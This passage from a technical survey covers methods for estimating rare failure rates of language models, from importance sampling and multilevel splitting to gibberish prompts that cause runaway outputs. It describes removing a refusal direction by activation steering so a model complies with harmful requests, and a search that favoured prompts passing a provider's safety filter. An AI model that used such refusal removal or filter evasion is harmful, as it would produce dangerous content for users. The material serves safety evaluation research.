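G(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(ℓ(x)/T)

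where ℓ(x) is the target token's logit for input x. Nobody can draw from this proposal directly, because that would require adding up its values over every possible input. MHIS uses a random walk instead. At each step, the walk picks a random position and uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, which turns input x into x′. It then computes the ratio

r = [G(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [G(x) · φ(x′ | x)]

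where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x. If r is at least 1, the walk moves to x′. Otherwise it moves with probability r and stays at x the rest of the time. The unknown constant in G cancels out of the ratio, and in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to G. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and used the next 2,048.

The weights still contain the unknown constant, which MHIS estimates from the same walks. This amounts to dividing by the sum of the weights, which failed in the bell-curve example. But Wu and Hilton report that most of the error in their experiments came from other steps.

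Both methods need a well-chosen temperature. Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 and chose the one that worked best on 100 tokens that were more common, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Like Uesato and colleagues, they used more common failures to prepare the search for rarer ones.

### Estimating without finding a failure

ITGIS and MHIS return zero if they never find an input that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton's third method, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), uses the model's *activations* instead of searching for such an input. These are the 512 numbers from which the model computes the logits in its last step.

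QLD collects the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and transforms them to be uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then splits each set of activations into two parts, one along the direction in which the smallest change would make the model output the target token, and one containing everything else. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives 65,536², or 4.3 billion, artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the first parts lets QLD count the successful combinations without checking each one.

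Recombination is most useful when both parts contribute equally to the target token. If a failure has a probability of one in 100 million, plain sampling needs about 100 million samples to find it. When the two parts contribute equally, QLD needs about 10,000, the square root of 100 million. If one part alone decides the output, recombination has no advantage over plain sampling.

The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if both parts tend to be large on the same unusual inputs, recombining them breaks up these pairs and changes the failure rate. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with a larger budget but then levelled off, still behind the other two methods. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

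### How the three methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ against the reference probability p with the *Itakura–Saito loss*:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's results with a fitted formula that raises zeros to a small positive number. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The "constant" column shows the loss from giving every token the same best-fitting number. This represents plain sampling, because plain sampling would almost never find these tokens within the budget.

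| Model | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average for every model. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens in larger models. Even the best score on the four-layer model, 1.48, corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low.

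The losses behind these averages varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of only 0.55 for the "A for American" lists, while ITGIS had 2.30, hardly better than the constant's 2.50. For Spanish text, ITGIS (1.66) and QLD (1.77) both did better than MHIS (2.19). An evaluator with a new input distribution would not know in advance which method to trust.

Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The table therefore measures how well each method does after correction, and the uncorrected estimates can be much worse. On the same benchmark, they found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high. They also note that the reference probabilities are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear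 about four times in 2³² runs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

All eight distributions draw the token at each position independently. ITGIS requires this independence, which also makes MHIS much easier to run. In real questions, however, each word depends on the ones before it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to generate the inputs, which would require changes to the methods. They also acknowledge that treating a single token as the failure is unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

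### Why estimate failures that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton ultimately want to use such estimates in training. After adversarial training, a model that resists one search method often remains vulnerable to another. If an estimate of the failure probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, developers could instead train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training again, because the estimate depends on the failures found. Training with a method such as QLD could also reduce failures that no search has found.

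An extreme example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, but estimating the string's probability is easy. If we treat the output as random, the probability is about one in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when it detects that it is no longer in training might be a similar case, if the signal it responds to is hard to find.

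So far this is an argument for further research. Wu and Hilton did not train a model this way, and the method that could make such training work was less accurate than the two that search for inputs. Training against a poor estimate could also lower the estimate without lowering the true failure rate.

### Rare mistakes in arithmetic

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the failures themselves as a guide. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine templates for school maths problems, with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. In one template, someone can juggle a certain number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. The model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are.

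A formula gives the right answer to every version, so a program can check each output exactly, and no judge's mistakes can affect the failure rate. But the wording of a question can still make a failure disputable. One template gives a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, then adds the teaspoons and cups into a single total. A model that converts cups into teaspoons is marked wrong, although a reader might blame the question.

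Kim and colleagues tested three relatively small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 answers, depending on the model and the test. Voting removes most one-off errors and leaves the problems that a model gets wrong repeatedly. It also means that the measured failure rate is that of the vote, not of a single answer. For example, Qwen's failure rate on one template was 0.15% with 4 votes and 0.06% with 16.

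The remaining failures were concentrated in particular input values. In the juggling problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one such case, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In the sugar problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. In a problem about fruit fields, 81% of Gemini's failures involved an area of 35.

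To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method with a separate probability for each value of each blank. They started with all values equally likely and ran ten rounds. After each round, they moved each probability a tenth of the way towards that value's weighted frequency among the failures. Finally, they mixed the resulting distribution with 10%, 30% or 50% of the original to make a defensive mixture.

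This version of the cross-entropy method has no score function or levels, unlike those in the previous section. A round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged, so the first failures have to come from plain sampling. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for this reason, since their humanoid agent would have needed far more than 300,000 runs to produce enough failures. Kim and colleagues could use it because failures were much more common in their tests.

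They report needing up to 156 times fewer problems for an equally precise estimate. That figure comes from Gemini on the fruit problem, with 16 votes and a mixture containing 10% of the original distribution. With eight votes the reduction was 2.75-fold, and with four votes there was practically none. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes with this mixture, the median reduction was about 2.8-fold. The reduction was more than tenfold in six combinations and less than twofold in 18.

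These figures include the work of fitting the proposal, but they are still somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues chose the most efficient sample sizes afterwards, from those whose confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. An evaluator can't do this without knowing the true rate.

They measured no failure rate as low as one in 100,000. The lowest was 1.7 in 10,000, for gpt-oss-20b with 24 votes. At a true rate of one in 100,000, even their largest rounds, with 100,000 problems each, would start with one failure on average. Where they found no failures, they give an upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million, based on a million draws. But these draws reused stored answers to the same 100,000 or so problems, so they are weaker evidence than a million new answers would be.

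The estimates distinguished models that ordinary benchmarks would rate as equally good. With 16 votes on a problem about the length of a fish, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Developers can also use the fitted proposal to see which input values cause failures.

### The conditions for a useful search

All three studies rely on a known input distribution, but they require different information about it. Wu and Hilton need the probability of every token at every position, and Kim and colleagues need a complete list of blanks and values. Uesato and colleagues only need a way to draw random starts with little compute. This condition is the easiest to meet for a real chatbot, because a company can draw questions from its logs without a formula for their probabilities.

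But the method of Uesato and colleagues saves only runs of the target, and the evaluator still has to draw and score the candidates. If one question in a million always gets a dangerous answer, the evaluator has to draw 100 million questions from the logs to get a relative error of 10%, as many as plain sampling needs. The predictor has to score all of them, so it must use much less compute than the chatbot and the judge.

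The guide also has to work where failures are rare. Weaker versions of the system must fail on similar inputs, gradients must lead towards the failure, and a search that learns from past failures must first find some. Only evaluators with access to the model's internals can use gradients. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the target token's logit provides a natural score, but no single logit measures how close a paragraph of medical advice is to recommending a dangerous dose.

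Finally, the failures have to cluster, and even a few outside the cluster greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose group i contains a share dᵢ of the inputs and causes a share φᵢ of the failures. If the evaluator changes only how often each group comes up, and failures are rare in every group, the largest possible saving over plain sampling is

1 / (Σ √(dᵢφᵢ))²

If 1% of the inputs cause all of the failures, the saving is a factor of 100. If that 1% causes 99% of the failures, the saving drops to a factor of 25. On the juggling problem, one fraction out of 31 accounts for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, so changing only that fraction's frequency can save at most a factor of about three. Kim and colleagues adjusted all the blanks and saved a factor of between 2.4 and 5.4. If every input is equally likely to fail, the formula gives 1, and no choice of inputs makes failures easier to find.

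## Reaching a rare failure through a series of likelier steps

Kim and colleagues needed plain sampling to produce a failure before they could begin their search, but *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which engineers call *subset simulation*, begins with near misses. Like the cross-entropy method, it moves through a series of increasing levels of a score function. It doesn't need a family of proposals or importance weights, because it works directly with the best samples found so far. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) trace the idea to 1950s research on particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

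Suppose a program can read the dose in each of the chatbot's answers and divide it by the largest safe dose. The result is the score s, and an answer is a failure if s reaches a threshold L_K. The evaluator places lower levels L₁, L₂ and so on beneath it. An answer that passes one level has also passed all the lower ones, so the failure probability is a product:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

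Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the share of answers above one level that are also above the next. A probability of one in a million is the product of six factors of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

### How the samples climb

With 1,000 samples, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 questions from the reference distribution, run the chatbot on each and score the answers.
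2. If at least 100 of the answers are failures, stop. Otherwise, set the next level so that the best 100 pass it.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 questions again.
4. Change each copy at random several times, for example by replacing a word, and run the chatbot after each change. Undo any change that takes the score below the level.
5. Return to step 2.

The estimate is a tenth for every level passed, multiplied by the share of failures in the last sample.

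The changes in step 4 must also keep the questions in their original proportions, or the sample will drift towards wordings that users rarely type. This is usually done with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which MHIS uses for its random walk. In the earlier bell-curve example, with the level at 1.28 and a copy at 1.5, a move to 1.1 falls below the level, so the copy stays where it is. A move to 1.9 passes the level, but the curve is only about half as high there as at 1.5, so the evaluator accepts the move about half the time. The rule requires only the ratio of the two probabilities, but nobody has a formula for even that ratio when the sample consists of real users' questions.

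If failure means a value above 4, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the values above 3.72 are also above 4, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct. Splitting also works when there are failures on both sides of 0. If the score is the distance from 0, the survivors come from both tails and the evaluator copies both kinds, whereas the cross-entropy method with a fixed-width curve averaged them to 0 and made no progress.

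### The precision of the estimate

In the one-in-a-million example, each factor has a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the copies become independent of the questions they came from, the six factors have independent errors, and

relative error = √(1.009⁶ − 1) ≈ 23%

The six rounds use 6,000 samples. Plain sampling with 6,000 questions has a 0.6% chance of finding any failure, and it would need about 18 million questions to reach the same precision. This comparison is a little too favourable to the six-round test, because a copy may need many changes before it is independent of the original, and each change requires a run of the chatbot. At 50 changes per copy, the whole test takes about 250,000 runs, still only about a seventieth of 18 million.

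Smaller steps reduce the error somewhat. In *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) studied a version that replaces only a few of its n samples at a time, assuming that the evaluator can draw a fresh, independent sample above any level. For large n, the estimate's relative variance is −ln(p)/n. With 1,000 samples and a failure probability of one in a million, the relative error is therefore about 12%. Replacing one sample at a time takes about 13,800 replacements. If the evaluator divided the same total over six levels, the error would be about 15%.

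Cérou and Guyader proved that, with enough samples, the adaptive method, which chooses its levels during the test, is as precise as one with the best possible levels fixed in advance.

### Similar copies and dead ends

Copies that stay close to their originals make the estimate less reliable. Cérou and Guyader divide the estimate's variance into a part that no evaluator can avoid and a part that depends on how well the copies mix. The second part is zero if a copy's chance of eventually failing no longer depends on which survivor it came from. If the changes made to the copies are too small, 1,000 copies carry little more information than the 100 survivors. After several rounds, most of the sample may descend from a few of the original questions.

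The score can also favor questions that never lead to the failure. Suppose the chatbot often recommends slightly too much of a common painkiller but never a dangerous amount. The dangerous doses come from questions about micrograms, which get ordinary scores until the chatbot confuses the units. The painkiller questions then fill the upper levels and crowd out the microgram questions.

Suppose only one in 1,000 of the questions above some level can turn into a dangerous one through small changes. The 100 survivors then have about a 10% chance of including such a question. About nine in ten tests therefore find no failure, and the rest give estimates that are about ten times too high on average. The average over many tests is right, as it was for importance sampling with a missed region, but no single test gives a close estimate.

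When a test gets stuck in this way, the levels stop rising, so the problem is at least visible. It is worse if the painkiller questions do produce a few dangerous doses, because the test then ends normally and returns an estimate that leaves out the failures involving micrograms.

### A search over prompts

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb and colleagues, 2019) brought splitting to image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a random walk through the space of input images. An image is a list of brightness values, so changing them slightly gives a slightly different image. Parulekar and Liu note that text is harder because it is discrete, with nothing halfway between two words.

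*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by varying a set of numbers and translating them into prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, starts with 200 random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the *embedding space* of a small language model, where each token is represented as a list of numbers. RARETRAP replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the target model. Small changes to the 200 numbers then change some of the tokens. The evaluator knows the exact distribution of the numbers and needs no access to the target's internals.

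Eshra and colleagues looked for answers that waste computing resources, which a program can measure without a judge. The two failures were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers with extreme repetition. To score repetition, they multiplied the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences in the answer and subtracted the product from 1. They counted scores of at least 0.99 as failures.

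The tests covered ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two commercial ones. Each test began with 200 prompts and stopped there if at least 20 caused a failure. Otherwise, RARETRAP used 1,000 prompts per level and kept the best tenth. The table shows the estimated failure rates for eight of the open-weight models. "Own" means the prompts came from the target's embedding space, and "shared" means they came from the embedding space of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

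| Model | Long answers, own | Long answers, shared | Repetition, own | Repetition, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% | 99% | 44.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% | 57.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% | 45.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% | 48.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
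| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% | 0.73% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.04% | 0.61% |

Of the two more recent open-weight models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning produced long answers to 0.13% of the shared prompts and Qwen3.8-27B to 7.2%. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting did so for 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort for 0.034%. At medium effort, Claude exceeded a reduced threshold of 6,000 tokens on 0.023% of prompts. The commercial models ran with their normal random sampling, so their rates also include chance variation in the answers.

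The prompts are strings of characters from several scripts with no clear request. Many of the answers begin sensibly and then fail to end. One from the DeepSeek model contains a remark that it should stop, then continues for almost 18,000 more tokens. One from the OLMo model repeats a single Korean character for thousands of tokens, then a lion emoji until it reaches the length limit. In nearly every GPT-5.4 failure, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have seen no answer. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, but only about 30% by the fourth level, because the search favoured prompts that got through.

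### The effect of the prompt distribution

Changing the source of the prompts raised some estimates and lowered others, in some cases by a factor of almost 60. With prompts from their own embedding spaces, the older Nemotron model had a far higher rate of long answers than Mistral, but on the shared prompts Mistral's rate was about ten times Nemotron's. Only the shared prompts allow a like-for-like comparison, and only for one kind of gibberish. Eshra and colleagues warn that these rates are not estimates of what happens in deployment.

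Smaller choices also affect the results. For Qwen3-14B with shared prompts, increasing the prompt length from 20 to 80 tokens reduced the estimated rate of long answers from 1% to 0.09%. When Eshra and colleagues replaced their formula with one that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, the median answer length from the older Nemotron model fell from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens.

Most of these failures were not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the first 200 prompts were enough, so no splitting took place. At the lowest rate, 0.023%, plain sampling with the same 3,700 prompts would have found about one failure, so splitting helped there. But its main advantage is at probabilities much lower than any in this study. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings, and the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within plain sampling's 95%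 confidence interval in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range these comparisons cover.

The paper's own results suggest that single runs are fairly noisy. For Qwen3-14B with shared prompts, one test estimated that 0.39% of answers reach 20,000 tokens, and another that 0.76% reach 32,768. Fewer answers should reach the higher threshold, so unless the two tests used different prompt distributions, the discrepancy is sampling error. If the copies were independent, each estimate would have a relative error of about 14%, which is too small to easily explain the discrepancy. But RARETRAP takes only nine steps from each survivor, so the copies probably remain similar, which would make the error larger.

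When Eshra and colleagues used 100 starting numbers instead of 200 for Qwen3-14B, with prompts from its own embedding space, the first two levels for answer length were both 275 tokens. At least nine in ten samples in the second round must therefore have had answers of exactly 275 tokens. Such ties arise because different starting numbers can give the same prompt, and different prompts can give answers of the same length. The standard formula still multiplies the estimate by one tenth for such a level, although practically every sample passes it, so the estimate is too low. Eshra and colleagues reported no probability for this test, and they acknowledge that their method does not correct for ties.

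### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu's method, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS), moves through the activations from which the model computes its next token, rather than through text. They used Wu and Hilton's small transformers and artificial input distributions, where a failure means that one particular token gets the highest logit. The score is that token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so a failure has a score above zero.

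GA-AMLS first collects the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and, like QLD, transforms their 512 coordinates to be uncorrelated and equally spread out. Parulekar and Liu then define a *prior*, π, which is a formula for how likely any set of activations is, including sets that no collected input produced. They treat the coordinates as independent and give each a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. A coordinate exceeds 5 about once in 490 draws under this prior, compared with once in 3.5 million under a standard normal distribution.

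The search starts with 2,000 of the collected activations and keeps the best 40% at each level. At that rate, a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 13 levels and one in a billion about 23. After copying the survivors, GA-AMLS moves each copy 900 times. Every move from u proposes

u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ

where h is the step size and ξ is random noise. The gradient term pulls the copy back towards typical activations. If the score of u′ is below the current level, the copy stays at u. Otherwise, the Metropolis–Hastings rule decides whether it moves.

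GA-AMLS is slow because it makes many moves, even though scoring a set of activations requires only the last step of the model. It took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and three to seven times as long as ITGIS and MHIS.

### The bias from the fitted prior

GA-AMLS estimates how often activations drawn from the prior would produce the target token. This matches the true probability only if the prior is accurate for the unusual activations that lead to rare tokens. The search may also reach activations that no text can produce. QLD has the same problem, and it assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, much as the GA-AMLS prior treats coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but point out that their assumption is explicit and an evaluator can replace it.

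They tested the effect of the prior on 12 tokens from each of three input distributions, using the two-layer model. For strings of hexadecimal characters, the thickness of the prior's tails made a large difference. With a normal prior, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. Thicker tails reduced this share to 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and zero with three. For the other two distributions, the prior had little effect on the estimates. A prior in which the coordinates share a common tail also reduced the 8% to zero, but that 8% was only one of the 12 tokens.

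Poor mixing does not seem to explain the errors. The scores of successive samples became practically unrelated after at most a few dozen of the 900 available moves. Repeated runs on the same token also agreed closely, typically to within about 25%. But the typical error varied from token to token by a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. An evaluator therefore can't detect this bias by repeating the test on the same token.

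### Scoring estimates that may be zero

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for a zero estimate. To avoid the correction that Wu and Hilton needed, Parulekar and Liu devised a loss that stays finite, the *Shifted-Power Bregman* (SPB) loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂

The integral adds up the cost of every probability between the truth and the estimate. The small number ε prevents division by zero when p̂ is 0. The factor in front makes an error of a given ratio cost about the same for common and rare events. The exponent α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 gives a symmetric one:

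2 · (√(p̂/p) + √(p/p̂) − 2)

| Estimate | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. Another setting gives the rarest events more weight.

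The penalty for a zero estimate depends strongly on ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, the penalty is about 30 for an event with probability 1 in a billion, but about 3,400 for one with probability 1 in 100,000. ITGIS and MHIS often return zero, so their exact losses mean little. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, these losses changed greatly, but the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD hardly changed.

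They also wanted a *proper scoring rule*, one that rewards an evaluator for reporting an honest expectation. The integral has this property, but the factor in front weakens it unless α is 2. Suppose an evaluator thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The expected failure rate is then about one in 200,000, but with α = 1.5, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in 10 million, 50 times lower. A developer who wants to know how many failures to expect needs the higher figure.

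### Why the ranking reverses

The test followed Wu and Hilton's, with up to 256 rare tokens from each of the eight input distributions. But Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the published code for QLD, which improved QLD's results. The table gives the average SPB loss over the distributions.

| Model | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
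| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalizes over- and underestimates equally, GA-AMLS does better than QLD on two of the models and about equally well on the third. When it penalizes underestimates more, QLD does better on all three. QLD's estimates are usually too high, which adds little to its loss at α = 2. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a few are far too low, and these account for most of its loss. On the two-layer model, the hexadecimal strings alone account for about 93% of GA-AMLS's average loss at α = 2. They also explain the near tie at α = 1.5, where without them the average loss would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

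None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. Even the best result at α = 1.5, a loss of 17, is equivalent to every estimate being about 110 times too high. QLD's errors vary less from token to token than GA-AMLS's, so dividing all its estimates by a suitable constant would remove part of the error. But QLD overestimates the rarest tokens most, so a constant chosen on more common tokens would be too small for them.

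The reference probabilities of the rarest tokens are somewhat uncertain because they rest on only about four observed events. This uncertainty is small compared with the errors of the estimates, but Parulekar and Liu still repeated the comparison without the least reliable tokens. The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 then became less consistent, especially on the two-layer model. The advantage held on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 observed events, or probabilities of roughly one to five in 100 million. For tokens with more than 2,000 events, QLD had lower losses than GA-AMLS on the two larger models (15 against 89 and 10 against 31).

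## How often one fixed input fails

Many of these searches end with an input that made the target model fail. If the model samples its answers at random, one failure isn't enough to determine the input's query risk. Suppose a search finds a question about a thyroid medicine that the chatbot answered with a dangerous dose. The same question might get a dangerous answer half the time, or once in 100,000 times. The question adds D(x) · Q(x) to the overall failure rate, so its contribution is 50,000 times larger in the first case. If a developer asks it ten more times and gets ten safe answers, that practically rules out the first case but not the second.

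Importance weights are easier to compute for answers to a fixed question than for users' questions, because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives M(y | x), the exact probability of answer y given question x. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can therefore compute exact importance weights.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

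Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. The requests contained no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers first took one "greedy" answer to each request at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1, where the model draws each token with the probability it has computed. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

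| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on five requests with greedy decoding, but on about 232 when it answered each request 10,000 times. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per request, but on more after about 1,000.

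The right-hand column counts requests that failed at least once, so it is not a failure rate. A request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and one with a query risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance. The judge's mistakes also add up over so many answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 63% of the requests.

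### An altered copy of the model as the proposal

To get by with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal, G(y | x), is a copy of the target model that they have altered so that it refuses less often. They draw k answers from the copy and compute

Q̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [M(yᵢ | x) / G(yᵢ | x)] · Fᵢ

This is the same estimator as before, with weights for answers instead of questions. Fᵢ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

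Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to the thyroid question once in 100,000 tries, and the altered copy does so once in 10. If the copy makes every dangerous answer 10,000 times as likely, 1,000 answers from it are enough to estimate the chatbot's failure rate with a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 11 million answers for the same precision. In practice, the copy raises the probability of some dangerous answers much more than others, and the resulting unequal weights increase the error.

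The alteration uses *activation steering*, which changes the model's activations while it writes. Angell and colleagues average the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, just before the answer begins. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate, so they use another 32 requests of each kind to select one. Removing the right direction makes the model comply with harmful requests but hardly changes its answers to harmless ones. The steered model replaces its activations h with

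h′ = h − λ · r · (r · h)

where λ is the steering strength. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 the direction is gone.

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the target model might almost never write them. Such answers have tiny weights and add almost nothing to the estimate, so Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the target in two more ways.

The first is mixing, where the copy draws each token from a blend of the steered and the original probabilities, with a share α of the original. No single token can then have a weight above 1/α. This is a weaker safeguard than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which applies the same limit to the whole sample, because the per-token limits multiply. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰.

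The second is switching, in which the altered copy writes only the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest. The target's own tokens all have a weight of 1, so only the first few affect the weight of the answer. If steering raises the average squared weight by 5% per token, 300 steered tokens raise it by a factor of about 2 million, but 20 raise it by a factor of only 2.7. Switching suits refusals because the first words often decide whether the model will comply. Angell and colleagues print one pair of answers in which the refusal begins with "I can't" and the harmful answer with "I can". Switching would probably help less when the failure comes late, as in an answer that gives three paragraphs of sensible advice and then the wrong dose.

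To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, they adapt the cross-entropy method. They generate answers to about a tenth of the requests, with randomly chosen settings for each answer. For every combination of settings, they then compute

loss = −(1/k) Σ wᵢ · Fᵢ · log G(yᵢ | x)

where wᵢ is the importance weight of answer i. The combination with the lowest loss makes the harmful answers found so far as likely as possible, with priority for those that the target itself is more likely to write. Trying another combination requires new probabilities for the existing answers but no new answers. Angell and colleagues then use the best combination for all 313 requests, although a request that fails in an unusual way might need different settings.

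### Checking the estimates against plain sampling

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate based on 1,000 answers from the altered copy with a plain estimate based on 10,000 answers from the target. The two estimates generally agreed for all five models. In a separate test with 500 answers per request, the chosen settings gave smaller errors than the other steering strengths the researchers tried.

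Importance sampling reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the plain test. This figure compares the number of answers, 500 or 1,000 from the copy against 10,000 in the plain test, so it isn't a measured difference in precision. It also leaves out the answers used to choose the settings, though one set of those answers serves all the requests.

The plain estimates are least reliable when failures are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers fail, the 95% confidence interval for the query risk is about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a plain test of that size finds one failure on average and often finds none.

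Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which the plain test found no failure, which removed about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. The lowest-risk requests therefore remain only if they happened to fail during the plain test. For example, a request with a query risk of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its plain estimate is at least ten times too high. A correct importance sampling estimate for that request would then appear to be wrong.

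Some of the estimates are far too low for plain sampling to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk is 5 × 10⁻¹², so plain sampling would need about 200 billion answers to find one failure on average. Such an estimate can come from a few harmful answers that the target would practically never write. If the target is more likely to fail in a way that the altered copy missed, the true risk could be many orders of magnitude higher, as in the two-sided bell-curve example. A harmless rewording of a request can also change its estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so a tiny estimate for one wording isn't evidence that the model is safe on that subject.

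### Flattery and invented facts

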